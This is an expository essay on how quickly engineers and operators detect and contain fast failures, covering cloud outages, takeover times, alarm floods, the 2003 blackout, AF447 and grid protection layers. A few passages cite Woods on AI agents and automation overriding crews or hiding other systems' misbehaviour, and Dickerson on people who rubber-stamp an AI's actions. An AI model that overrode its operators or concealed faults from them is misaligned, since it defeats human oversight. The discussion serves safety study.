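AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to a conflict between two copies of an automated program called the Enactor. Another program, the Planner, regularly draws up a list of addresses for the database, and three independent copies of the Enactor put the latest list into effect. Before it starts, an Enactor checks that its list is newer than the one in use. That night one Enactor passed this check and then ran unusually slowly. Meanwhile, another Enactor finished applying a much newer list and began deleting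 old ones. The slow Enactor then overwrote the new list with its old one, and the other Enactor's clean-up deleted that old list because it was many versions out of date. This removed every address for the database and left all the Enactors unable to apply another list, so people had to repair the system.

In this failure, every system that tried to open a new connection to the database through its regional address failed at once, with no gradual build-up.

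AWS gives no time for detection but says the affected teams began work immediately. They identified the DNS fault in 50 minutes. After another 37 minutes, they had used temporary measures to repair some of the internal tools they needed for the rest of the recovery. They restored the addresses 2 hours and 37 minutes after the outage began, so the repair took about twice as long as the diagnosis.

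Customers had problems for nearly 12 hours after that. AWS's EC2 service rents out virtual servers, and a management program keeps track of the physical machines that run them by holding a "lease" on each one, which it renews every few minutes. Renewals need the DynamoDB database, so leases expired throughout the outage. When DynamoDB came back, the program tried to renew them all at once. In simplified form, if N machines are waiting and the program can process c per minute, the last one waits N/c minutes. If that is longer than the time allowed for a renewal, the later attempts time out and go back into the queue. The program was then working continuously without making progress, which AWS calls "congestive collapse".

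Engineers had no established procedure for this, and they worked carefully for fear of making it worse. They tried several measures before finding one that worked, an hour and 49 minutes after the database had recovered. They limited the incoming work and restarted some of the management servers, which emptied the queues. Renewing all the leases took another 74 minutes.

By then the delay had created a backlog elsewhere. New virtual servers started up without working network connections because the system that distributes network settings had hours of changes to catch up on. This confused the health checks on AWS's load balancers, which share traffic among servers. The checks kept failing on servers that were healthy, and automatic safeguards responded by taking working capacity out of service. Connection errors began at 5:30 a.m. local time, but monitoring did not detect the problem until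 6:52. That was a delay of 82 minutes, at a moment when much of the company's engineering staff must already have been on alert. The errors affected only some customers and came and went, which probably made them harder to notice than a complete failure. Engineers ended this part of the outage at 9:36 by switching the automatic safeguard off. (AWS has since planned a velocity control, which would cap how much capacity the safeguard can remove.)

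According to AWS, the event ended at 2:20 p.m., 14 hours and 32 minutes after it began. Some customers of its Redshift data-analysis service remained affected until 4:05 the next morning.

The AWS outage shows a weakness in treating containment as a single moment. Engineers contained the original fault in under three hours, but by then it had created the conditions for new failures in other systems, and each of these had to be detected and diagnosed separately.

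### Microsoft 365: three hours to see which way the cause ran

The longest service outage in the table began at 16:20 UTC on 12 November 2026, when many Microsoft 365 users lost access to their email. Traffic to Exchange Online, the email service, passes through a large group of gateway servers. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) attributes the outage to a hidden defect that made these servers stop responding under heavy load.

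The defect came from a fix that Microsoft began installing in July and that had run worldwide for more than three months without trouble. In a post quoted in ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), Charles Lamanna, the executive vice-president responsible, wrote that load tests had missed the defect because they mostly used weaker machines, and it was worse on newer ones with more processor cores. Three ordinary conditions then coincided. The Teams messaging service had moved its traffic onto the same gateway about 15 hours earlier. Nearly 14 percent of the gateway's capacity was out of service, which Lamanna attributed to an unrelated issue the day before and Microsoft's final report attributed to planned maintenance. It was also the busiest part of the North American day.

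The failures cascaded because each server that failed added load to the rest, making the next failure more likely. If a fraction f of the servers stops working and the total load stays the same, each remaining server has to carry 1/(1 − f) times its former load. With 14 percent missing, that is 16 percent more, which the gateway had room for. With half missing, the load on each server doubles, and with 80 percent missing it is five times the original. The system that normally protects users by steering them to healthy servers passed the overload on to those servers. The gateway's internal partitions should have confined the damage but did not, "due to a separate issue" that Lamanna did not explain, according to iTnews' *Microsoft says three-month-old bug behind global M365 outage*.

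Lamanna wrote that the defect had hit servers across the fleet in less than two hours, and that at the lowest point more than 80 percent of servers were unresponsive. He did not say when the low point came, but news reports often combined the two figures and claimed that 80 percent failed within two hours. It's also unclear which servers the percentage covers. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026), a summary of the final report, applies it only to servers in North America.

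Microsoft's engineers took about three hours, until 19:20 UTC, to establish that the cause was missing servers, not extra traffic. Their first public updates had blamed "elevated load". Outlook India's *Microsoft Fixes Global Outage After Over 24 Hours* reports that the company reversed this some hours later and said that traffic had not risen at all. Each surviving server really was overloaded, so an engineer looking at any one of them would have seen too much traffic. Only a count of the servers still working would have shown that missing servers had caused the overload.

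So the cascade had run through the fleet for at least an hour before the engineers knew what kind of failure it was. It was much slower than the Slammer worm or a 400-millisecond crash. Two hours is long enough to assemble a team, and Cloudflare's engineers resolved their December outage in a fifth of that time. The engineers might still have contained the failure with a wrong diagnosis, since limiting traffic relieves an overloaded server whatever caused the overload. But if they had acted on the belief that demand had surged, they could have spent their time looking for the source of the surge while the servers kept failing.

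Recovery took most of the remaining time. Rediff's *Why Microsoft took so long to recover from massive outage* quotes Lamanna's explanation that restarted servers received so much waiting traffic that they stopped responding again. Mail servers outside Microsoft added to the load by repeatedly resending undelivered messages. Microsoft had not designed its automatic recovery tools for such a broad failure. Its usual rollback tools could not quickly undo a change that was months old, so engineers had to write an update that restored the earlier code.

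El Cronista lists five steps for each server: take it out of service, restart it, install the update, restart it again and return it to use. A few repaired servers would have been overloaded immediately, so engineers worked on large blocks of servers, in some cases more than half a region. The first part of the gateway was running its old code again at 07:20 UTC on 13 November, 15 hours after the outage began.

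By Microsoft's times, as reported in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, the whole outage lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, ending at 16:10 UTC on 13 November. Microsoft then monitored the service and cleared delayed email for another 12 hours before declaring the incident resolved. Teams and the file-storage services were less affected. Unlike Exchange, they could move off the faulty gateway, and Teams chats and meetings worked for most of the outage.

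### When the repair tools fail too

In September 2020, an update stopped Microsoft's sign-in service, then called Azure Active Directory, from letting people into their accounts. Microsoft normally tests an update on internal systems and then releases it in stages over several days. ZDNET's *Microsoft's Azure AD authentication outage* reports that a defect in the release system sent this update to every stage at once. Engineers knew within five minutes that something was wrong. The automatic rollback, which returns software to its previous version and ought to be the quickest way to end such an outage, failed because the same defect had corrupted the records it relied on. Engineers had to change the service's settings by hand, and finished about two and a half hours after the outage began. Some customers waited more than two hours longer.

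In January 2023 an engineer changed the address of one router in Microsoft's global network, and the command caused every other router to recalculate its routes, during which they could not forward traffic properly. Microsoft puts the start at 07:08 UTC, and ZDNET's *That big Microsoft 365, Teams, and Outlook outage* gives the later times. Monitoring detected the problem at 07:12. Engineers identified the command at 08:20, when the network was already recovering on its own, and most services were back by 09:00. But the disruption had paused the automatic systems that remove unhealthy equipment and balance traffic. Nobody had restarted them, and some routes began losing data again at 09:35. The network fully recovered at 12:43, after engineers restarted those systems manually. More than half of the outage came after the original problem had mostly cleared up.

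The gap between containment and repair was widest for CrowdStrike, whose security software runs on many corporate computers. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, the company distributed a faulty data file that crashed Windows machines. It withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes, so machines that connected later were safe. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million machines had crashed by then. Many crashed again at every restart, before they could download a correction, so somebody had to start each one in a special mode and delete the file. CrowdStrike reported that about 99 percent of its Windows installations were back online by the evening of 29 July.

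Containment in 78 minutes would be a respectable result for most of the outages in the table, but it was far too slow for a file sent to millions of machines without going to a small group first. A response within ten minutes would have reduced the number of crashed machines, but it would not have sped up the repair of each one.

### What larger samples show

Studies based on providers' internal records give a better idea of how long a typical response takes than seven notorious outages can. *Evolve or Die* (Govindan et al., 2016) examines more than 100 post-mortems (reviews that engineers write after an incident) of failures in Google's networks. About 80 percent of the failures lasted between 10 and 100 minutes. Google wrote post-mortems only for failures with a significant impact, so minor ones that engineers fixed quickly are missing.

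*How to Fight Production Incidents?* (Ghosh, Shetty and colleagues, 2022) studied 152 severe incidents in Microsoft Teams. Bugs in code or configuration caused about 40 percent of them, but engineers ended nearly 80 percent of the incidents without correcting any code or configuration. They rolled back to an earlier version, moved traffic elsewhere, added capacity or restarted something. So in most of these incidents, engineers did not need a full explanation before acting. The November 2026 outage was an exception, because Exchange traffic could not move elsewhere and quick rollbacks did not work.

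Ghosh and colleagues also found that code bugs, and failures in other services that Teams relied on, took longer to detect than other faults. Large providers rarely publish median detection times in minutes, perhaps because customers would compare them. The three to five minutes in the table may therefore be typical of sudden, large failures but too optimistic for subtler ones. AWS, for example, took 82 minutes to notice its load balancer errors.

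The broadest collection of public incident reports is the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID). Its 2021 report covered somewhat under 2,000 incidents and found that 53 percent ended within two hours, so the median was a little under two hours, but a long tail of incidents lasted much longer. The 2022 report covered nearly 10,000 incidents and found no reliable relation between an incident's duration and its severity.

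### Why the average repair time misleads

Many firms track their mean time to repair (MTTR) and treat a fall in it as evidence that they are responding better. The VOID argues that they should stop, because a few very long incidents dominate the mean.

Štěpán Davidovič, an engineer at Google, tested how much this distorts the measure in *Incident Metrics in SRE* (2021). He took incident durations from three companies and repeatedly drew two random groups from each company's records. He shortened every incident in one group by 10 percent, to simulate a tool that always worked, and then compared the two averages. The shortened group had the longer average in 38 percent of the comparisons for one company, 40 percent for another and 20 percent for the third, so a company that judged the tool by its MTTR would quite often have concluded that it did harm.

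The mean has a further defect when response time is compared with spread time. The comparison depends on the share of responses that take longer than the intervention window, which neither the mean nor the median gives. Suppose a firm has 100 incidents and contains 90 in five minutes, nine in an hour and one in 24 hours. Its median response time is five minutes and its mean is about 24 minutes. Both are within a 30-minute window, but the firm responds too late in ten of the 100 incidents.

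### Which incidents become public

The same invented firm illustrates selection bias. Suppose it publishes a report only when an incident has lasted an hour or more. Readers then see ten incidents with a median of one hour and a mean of 3 hours and 18 minutes, although the median for all its incidents is five minutes. Real firms don't follow such a strict rule, but they mostly write at length about outages that customers noticed and complained about. A fault that an automatic safeguard stops in seconds may never get a public report. Public timelines therefore tend to make engineers look slower than they usually are.

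Other omissions bias the figures in the opposite direction. A fault that nobody notices has no detection time, so it is missing from the tables. The firms that publish full timelines are those that worked out what had happened and were willing to explain it. In *Why Does the Cloud Stop Computing?*, Gunawi and colleagues (2016) collected 597 outages at 32 internet services from news stories and public post-mortems, and could find no stated cause for more than half of them. If operators struggled to understand many of those outages, the published diagnosis times are too short.

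Even a careful timeline depends on where it starts and stops. Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, points out that Microsoft's incident display showed a start of 10:05 GMT, apparently by mistake, while the service history gave 16:20. His organisation was without normal email for nearly 18 hours, not 24. A customer in another region, or one who used only Teams, would give a different figure. These differences hardly matter for judging whether engineers needed minutes or hours, but they make it unwise to rank providers by their published times.

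Public reports are thus good evidence that skilled engineers at large firms, with monitoring that works and full authority over their own systems, can still take hours to contain a severe failure. They are poor evidence of how often this happens, because they leave out the incidents that firms contained quickly and never wrote up.

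## What operators can take in during a fast failure

The engineers who dealt with the big cloud outages worked in teams and usually had hours. An operator in a control room or cockpit may have only minutes or seconds, so the response is limited by how much one or two people can notice and understand in that time.

### Reaction and takeover times

Simple reaction time, with one signal, one button and nothing to decide, is the fastest response psychologists commonly measure. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, asked 1,469 adults to press a button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. They took 231 milliseconds on average, or 213 after a correction for delays in the screen and the mouse. Knight Capital's faulty system made about 300 trades in that time. The test conditions also made it easy to respond quickly, because each person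 had practised 20 times, knew what to look for and which finger to use, and always waited less than two seconds for the next target.

Drivers of partly automated cars have a harder task, because they may have to take back control when the automation reaches its limits. Takeover time runs from the warning, or from the event itself, to the driver's first steering, braking or button press. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 experiments. Their mean was 2.72 seconds, about twelve times the simple reaction time, and they ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

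Part of that range reflects choice, since drivers take longer when they have more time. They averaged 2.25 seconds in urgent situations and 3.95 in relaxed ones. In experiments that made direct comparisons, drivers also responded one second faster on their second takeover than on their first, and about half a second faster when they could anticipate the request. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds.

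Real drivers probably respond more slowly than these averages. Most of the experiments tested the same people more than once, whereas a real failure may be a driver's first. The averages also exclude drivers who never responded. Almost all of the experiments also used simulators, although the lack of real danger may have made some drivers slower.

The figure is lower in real cars. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers had recorded. But manufacturers' test drivers are paid to watch for these moments. Liang and colleagues also warn against planning around an average, because takeover times have a long tail of slow responses. Warning drivers much earlier only partly helps, because they may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

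Takeover time ends at the driver's first action, which may come before the danger is contained. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, used recordings from real roads to study 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when its driver-assistance system switched off. In 78.5 percent of the cases, the time to collision (the gap between the vehicles divided by their closing speed) fell lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. They estimate that half of these conflicts took more than about two seconds to resolve, and a quarter took more than five. The drivers weren't necessarily making things worse, since brakes take time to work and the vehicle ahead may have been slowing too.

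The time people take to respond to one clear, expected alert is a lower bound on how long operators take to respond to a failure. A driver can see the hazard through the windscreen and has only a few plausible actions to choose from. An operator facing a failure in a large automated system may have to find out which part has failed, whether the instruments are accurate, and what the automation is already doing about it.

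### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave people the rest, which is mostly watching the machine and taking over when something unusual happens. Unusual situations need more skill than ordinary ones, but automation has taken away the ordinary work through which people used to gain that skill.

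Manual skill fades first without practice. A practised operator brings a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, whereas someone out of practice overshoots, has to correct, and then can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from his own last action. Knowledge of how the process behaves also fades, because people retain it by using it. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day depended on the experience of former manual operators, which their successors would never have.

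Operators also lose track of what the system is doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive in the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process before taking control. An operator who has to take over from a machine in the first minute of a failure must decide what to do without that feel for the process. In a fast failure, this is probably the most serious of the three losses, because training can maintain skill and knowledge but can't teach anyone the current state of a plant in advance.

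Bainbridge argued that operators cannot be expected to watch continuously for a failure, because even highly motivated people cannot monitor a display for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on it. Alarms therefore have to detect problems, and she asked who would notice if the alarms stopped working. Operators also cannot follow a computer's reasoning as it happens if the computer decides faster than a person can and takes more into account. They can judge only whether the results look acceptable. The results may look acceptable for too long, because a controller hides a growing fault when it compensates for it.

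Bainbridge thought that how much people can help in an emergency depends on how fast the failure is. If a process can safely run on for several minutes, an operator can work out what is wrong and shut it down. In some faster failures, an operator can still gain time with a well-rehearsed manual response. But if a failure does its damage within a few seconds, Bainbridge thought that only a reliable automatic response would do, and that nobody should build the process if such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

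### Experiments on people out of the loop

Researchers call operators "out of the loop" when they watch a system instead of controlling it. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, tested what happens when such people suddenly get control back. Thirty students played a game in which they had to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of a screen. The four parts of the work were monitoring the screen, coming up with options, choosing one and carrying it out. Kaber and Endsley created ten levels of automation by giving each part to the student, the computer or both. Each student played four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the automation cut out three times at random moments and left the student in full control for a minute.

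While the automation worked, students dealt with the most boxes when they did the planning and the computer carried out the actions. When the automation failed, people recovered less well if the computer had been carrying out the actions for them, according to Endsley and Kaber (1999), *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, which appears to be a fuller account of the same experiment.

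Thirty students is a small sample for ten levels of automation. Skills don't decay in ten minutes, so the experiment mostly measures how people lose track of the system's current state. It leaves out the gradual loss of skill that Bainbridge had in mind, which takes years. Three failures in ten minutes would also keep anyone alert. Professional operators see far fewer failures but have far more training, and it isn't obvious which difference matters more. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* reports "somewhat mixed results" from the few systematic studies of how the degree of automation affects people.

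Recent tests with AI assistance show a similar trade-off. In *npj Digital Medicine*, Morey and colleagues (2025) asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to assess ten real patient histories for signs of an approaching emergency, with and without AI predictions. The predictions improved their judgement when they were most accurate and damaged it when they were most misleading. David D. Woods, an engineer at Ohio State University who has studied control rooms and cockpits for decades, describes the same mixture of help and harm in a set of conference slides. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) adds that explanations from the AI did not improve the joint result. An operator who has two minutes rather than an hour has to decide whether to trust a doubtful prediction without checking it against the raw data.

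### Alarm floods

Alarms are meant to compensate for poor human vigilance, but one fault in a large plant can set off hundreds of them. An alarm flood occurs when alarms arrive faster than an operator can read and act on them. ISA-18.2, the International Society of Automation's standard for the process industries, defines a flood as starting when one operator receives more than ten alarms in ten minutes and ending when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. The British industry guide EEMUA 191 recommends that each operator receive, on average, no more than about one alarm every ten minutes during normal operation.

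The Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales far exceeded these figures on 24 July 1994. In its 1997 report, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) traced the trouble to a lightning storm that upset the plant shortly before 9 a.m. One vessel's outlet valve was stuck shut while the control system showed it as open, and liquid kept flowing into the vessel. At 1:23 p.m. about 20 tonnes of escaped hydrocarbons exploded, injuring 26 people, none seriously.

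In the last 11 minutes, the two operators received 275 alarms. If they shared them equally, each received about 125 per ten minutes, more than twelve times the rate at which an alarm flood begins. If an operator needed 30 seconds to read, check and act on each alarm, the two could have handled 44 in that time, leaving 231 untouched. Alarm priorities gave them little help, because the plant had classed nearly nine in ten of its alarms as high priority.

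The Milford Haven operators had more than four hours between the storm and the explosion, although the accident is best known for the alarm flood in the last 11 minutes. HSE criticised the attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The operators' displays showed many individual readings but gave no simple overview of the process. Comparing how much liquid was entering and leaving the vessel would have revealed the problem without any alarms. The alarm flood made diagnosis harder at the end, but the operators had been treating symptoms since the morning.

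Engineers can reduce alarm floods in several ways. They can require a reading to stay beyond its limit for some seconds before it triggers an alarm, which removes alarms that flicker on and off. They can group alarms with a common cause and show the first one most prominently. They can also suppress alarms that a known event makes pointless, such as low-flow alarms downstream of a pump that has just stopped.

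All three reduce the number of alarms, but it is harder to show that they help operators respond better. In a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2000, O'Hara, Brown and colleagues put six two-person crews of professional nuclear operators through simulated disturbances with eight alarm designs, some of which filtered out more alarms than others. The crews coped under every design, and their performance showed few clear differences between designs. This may be only because skilled crews can work around a mediocre alarm system.

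Reducing the number of alarms also has drawbacks. A ten-second delay on an alarm hardly matters in a refinery, but the number of machines infected by the Slammer worm more than doubled in that time. Suppressing alarms also requires someone to work out beforehand which ones won't matter, and that judgment can be wrong for a new kind of failure.

Meaningless alarms can also do damage at a slower pace. Mikey Dickerson, the first head of the US Digital Service, described an example in a March 2026 opinion piece for Military Times. The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine introduced in 1982, stopped so often with unexplained error messages that its operators got used to pressing a key dozens of times a day to continue. One operator did so several times while the machine repeatedly overdosed a patient. Dickerson expects people whose only job is to approve an AI system's actions to form the same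 habit.

### The 2003 blackout: an hour without alarms

Bainbridge asked who would notice if an alarm system failed. On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, operators at the Ohio power company FirstEnergy went almost an hour and a half without noticing that theirs had, according to the 2004 final report of the US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force.

FirstEnergy's alarm software stopped working shortly after 2:14 p.m. and gave no sign that it had. The operators took the lack of alarms to mean that nothing was wrong. At 3:05 a high-voltage line sagged into a tree and shut down. A second line failed the same way at 3:32 and a third at 3:41, and each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. Other grid operators telephoned about disturbances, but FirstEnergy's staff could find no matching alarms and tended to discount the reports. The company's computer support staff knew that the servers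 were failing and restarted them, but did not make sure the operators knew the alarms were down.

The operators began to realise that their alarm system had failed at about 3:42, 37 minutes after the first line failure. Just before 4:06, the loss of another major line set off an uncontrollable cascade, and some seven minutes later about 50 million people in the United States and Canada had no power. The Task Force thought that cutting off about 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 4:06 might have prevented the cascade. Operators who had believed until 3:42 that the afternoon was normal would have had to take that drastic step within 24 minutes, about as long as Bainbridge's manual operators took to get a feel for a plant that was working properly.

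Nobody could have stopped the blackout by hand during the last seven minutes, but operators had an hour to act before then. They lost most of that hour because their alarm system had failed. An inexpensive remedy is to have the alarm software send a regular signal to a separate monitor, which sounds an alarm if the signal stops. With a signal every minute, the monitor would have caught the failure within about a minute. Instead, it went unnoticed for 88 minutes.

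### Holding on to the wrong explanation

Even with working instruments and a manageable number of alarms, people can misread a failure. Once they have an explanation, they tend to interpret new evidence to fit it. For example, Cloudflare's engineers took their offline status page as further evidence of an attack.

Trying not to settle on an explanation causes its own problems. *The Dynamics of Action-Oriented Problem Solving* (Rudolph, Morrison and Carroll, 2009) drew on simulations in which trainee anaesthetists had to find out why a patient was not getting enough air. Some trainees stuck to one explanation despite contrary signs, while others moved from one explanation to the next without testing any properly. Acting on a plausible guess often produces the information that confirms or refutes it, so waiting for certainty wastes time.

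Air France Flight 447 shows how little time operators may have to change their minds. The French accident investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report on the crash in 2012. On 1 June 2009 the aircraft, an Airbus A330 with 228 people on board, was crossing the Atlantic at 35,000 feet when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and one of the two co-pilots took the controls and pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed and lost speed. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a stall warning sounded for 54 seconds. In a stall the wings no longer produce enough lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover, but the co-pilot mostly kept it raised.

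The captain had been resting and came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was falling at roughly 10,000 feet a minute, and his two colleagues could not tell him why. The airspeed readings had been wrong for only about a minute, but the crew no longer trusted their instruments. About two minutes in, the co-pilot at the controls said he thought they were flying at a crazy speed and briefly extended the brakes on the wings, which makes sense only if he thought the aircraft was going too fast. The crew never said that they were in a stall before the aircraft hit the sea, four minutes and 23 seconds after the autopilot disconnected.

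The stall warning made the diagnosis harder. Its designers had made it ignore readings at very low speeds, which are unreliable, so it stopped when the aircraft slowed too much. When the co-pilot lowered the nose, the speed rose, the readings became valid again and the warning came back. Lowering the nose was the correct action, but to someone unsure what was wrong, it would have seemed to cause the problem.

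The BEA could only infer what the pilots believed. The remark about speed suggests that they had the wrong explanation, but other remarks suggest that they had none. The initial fault was brief, and holding the aircraft's normal attitude and engine power would probably have kept it flying safely until the readings returned. The pilots had not trained for unreliable airspeed at high altitude, where the autopilot normally flies. Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" describes this problem, in which operators get little practice at the tasks they must take over when automation fails.

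### Crews that recover in time

Woods expects AI agents to create more situations of this kind. His slides draw on a re-analysis by Rayo and colleagues of 18 aviation incidents and accidents in which automation misbehaved. Automated systems sometimes overrode the crew's attempts to fix problems, or hid the misbehaviour of other automated systems. Links between systems spread faults that might otherwise have stayed local. Excess alerts obscured the important ones, and misbehaving automation often sped up events, sometimes during phases of flight when the crew was already busy.

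Woods thinks that AI agents pose the same danger, because an agent can act sensibly on a model of the world that is out of date. The more authority people give it, the more harm it can do before someone notices the mismatch. He wants displays that show what automated agents are about to do next, so that operators can anticipate events. He also wants tests of how people and agents work together after a disruption. Woods offers no measurements of AI agents in these settings, so for now his case rests on an analogy with cockpits.

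In the same 18 cases, crews also played a central part in resolving the misbehaviour, usually by reconfiguring the automation. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues more broadly that engineers tend to treat human variability as a liability, but their procedures and automation would rarely work if people did not adapt them to circumstances. A sample of incidents and accidents will also miss many quick recoveries, as public reports of cloud outages do.

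Operators have sometimes recovered quickly. In October 2008, a computer on a Qantas Airbus A330 sent false data to the flight controls, which pushed the nose down without warning. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau, the pilots responded promptly and limited the loss of height to about 650 feet, although the sudden movements injured more than 100 people. The crew could not prevent the initial injuries, but they did prevent a crash while false stall and overspeed warnings were sounding.

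In January 2009, birds disabled both engines of US Airways Flight 1549 shortly after it took off from LaGuardia Airport in New York. The crew landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later, and all 155 people on board survived. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the crew had completed only part of the relevant checklist, which was meant for an engine failure at cruising altitude, when a crew would have far more time. The captain started the auxiliary power unit well before the checklist called for it, which kept the aircraft's electrical systems working.

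The Board also had pilots try a return to LaGuardia in a simulator. Some succeeded when they turned back immediately. In the one attempt that allowed 35 seconds to recognise the problem and make a decision, the pilot did not reach the runway. By the time a real crew could have understood what had happened, it was probably too late to return safely, but the plane could still reach the river.

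## Automatic protection and slower human supervision

Power grids have relied for about a century on the kind of automatic response that Bainbridge wanted for the fastest failures. A grid stores almost no electricity, so generation has to match demand every second, which operators could not manage by hand. Engineers therefore built automatic layers that act quickly on simple measurements, and left people to supervise them and make the slower decisions.

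### The layers of a power grid

Most of these layers respond to frequency. Alternating current in Europe completes 50 cycles a second, or 50 hertz (Hz), and the heavy rotors of conventional generators turn in step with it. When demand exceeds generation, the rotors give up some of their energy and slow down, so the frequency falls. It rises when generation exceeds demand. Frequency therefore shows whether the whole grid is in balance, and a device anywhere on the network can measure it.

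The times in the table are typical ones, mostly for continental Europe.

| Layer | What sets it off | Time to act | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protective relays, which open switches to cut off a faulty line or machine | a short circuit, or current or voltage outside set limits | about 0.1 seconds | until someone reconnects the equipment |
| Frequency response from generators and batteries | any sizeable departure from 50 Hz | full effect in 10 to 30 seconds | 15 to 30 minutes |
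| Automatic load shedding, which disconnects customers in blocks | frequency below about 49 Hz | a few tenths of a second | until operators reconnect them |
| Secondary control, which brings the frequency back to 50 Hz | any imbalance that remains | full effect in about 5 minutes | as long as the reserves last |
| Redispatch, in which operators order plants to change their output | forecasts, alarms and judgement | 10 to 15 minutes for a plant that is ready, hours for a cold one | hours |

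Load shedding acts faster than frequency response but starts later, because it triggers only at a lower frequency. Engineers have therefore ordered these two layers by how much they disrupt customers. All four automatic layers respond to a change in frequency or voltage whatever its cause, so they can contain a fault that nobody has diagnosed.

### When a slow supervisor is fast enough

Engineers call this arrangement time-scale separation. Suppose that, counting from the start of a fault, the fast layer has settled by time s and can hold the system safe until time h. The slower layer starts to act at time a and has fully taken over by time b. The design works if

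s < a and b < h,

preferably with a good margin in both. The fast layer has to settle before the slower one acts, and it has to hold the system safe for longer than the slower one needs.

Britain's 2019 rules applied this to two kinds of frequency response. Primary response had to reach full strength within 10 seconds and last for another 20. Secondary response (a British term, different from the secondary control in the table) had to reach full strength within 30 seconds and last for another 30 minutes. Under these rules, secondary response had to be at full strength by the time primary response was allowed to stop. The control room then had half an hour to find replacement power.

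The first condition matters because a supervisor who acts too early will respond to readings that are still changing. Suppose the fast layer's remaining error shrinks as e^(−t/3), with t in seconds. After three seconds, 37 percent of the error is left. A supervisor who tries to correct it then will overshoot, because the fast layer is already removing it. After 30 seconds, about 0.005 percent is left, and the supervisor can safely ignore it.

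The mathematics behind this is called singular perturbation. Take a quantity x that changes quickly and a quantity y that changes slowly:

ε × dx/dt = f(x, y)

dy/dt = g(x, y)

Here ε is a small number, and the smaller it is, the faster x moves. If x settles quickly, anyone interested in y can set ε to zero. The first equation then becomes f(x, y) = 0, so x is always at its resting value for the current y. An operator who orders a power station to produce another 100 megawatts (MW) makes this approximation without thinking about it when she treats the new output as already reached and ignores how the valves will move over the next few seconds. The perturbation is "singular" because setting ε to zero removes a rate of change from the equations, whereas an ordinary small change would only adjust it.

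The Russian mathematician Andrey Tikhonov showed around 1950 that the shortcut is valid only if x returns to rest after a disturbance. If x keeps moving away from rest instead, its speed makes matters worse, and a slow supervisor has no stable system to supervise.

### A falling frequency, second by second

On a hypothetical grid with a demand of 30,000 MW, the rotors store 150,000 megawatt-seconds of energy. If a power station producing 1,500 MW fails, the rotors supply the missing power and lose 1 percent of their stored energy each second. Stored energy varies with the square of speed, so the rotors slow by about half a percent per second, and the frequency falls by 0.25 Hz per second. If nothing responds, the frequency takes 4.8 seconds to fall from 50 Hz to 48.8 Hz, the level at which load shedding begins in Britain.

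With a frequency response that rises steadily to 1,500 MW over eight seconds, the shortage averages 750 MW during that time. The frequency falls at an average of 0.125 Hz per second and stops at 49.0 Hz, and no customer loses power. If the response lasts for 30 minutes and the operators need ten to bring in a replacement plant, they have a margin of 20 minutes. If the response comes from batteries that run out after five minutes, and nothing has replaced them by then, the batteries only delay the failure, because the frequency starts to fall again from 49.0 Hz and reaches 48.8 Hz in 0.8 seconds.

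Suppose instead that only three-quarters of the response arrives. The frequency then passes 48.8 Hz after about 7.3 seconds, when the grid is still short of roughly 470 MW. Load shedding disconnects 5 percent of demand, or 1,500 MW, which turns the shortage into a surplus of about 1,000 MW, and the frequency rises. One customer in twenty has no electricity, but the operators again have time to find a replacement. (The calculation leaves out a small benefit, which is that many motors draw less power as the frequency falls.)

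### Nuclear plants and the first half hour

Before a regulator licenses a nuclear reactor, the reactor's designers calculate what would happen in a range of accidents, such as a broken cooling pipe. In many countries they have to assume that the operators do nothing useful for a set period, often 30 minutes. Automatic systems alone have to keep the plant within its safety limits until then. Engineers say that the analysis "credits" no operator action during that time.

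The exact rule varies. The International Atomic Energy Agency's design requirements call for minimizing the need for operators to intervene at short notice, and for proof that they have enough time to decide and act. Britain's nuclear regulator expects automatic protection against any fault that develops in less than about 30 minutes. The designers of the EPR, a French-German reactor, assumed no action from the control room for 30 minutes and none elsewhere in the plant for an hour. They count from the first significant signal to the operators, so the time a fault stays hidden before then is not included. A US industry standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, has set minimum times by type of event, from about five minutes for common, mild ones to about 20 for rare, severe ones, with extra time for each step the operators must take.

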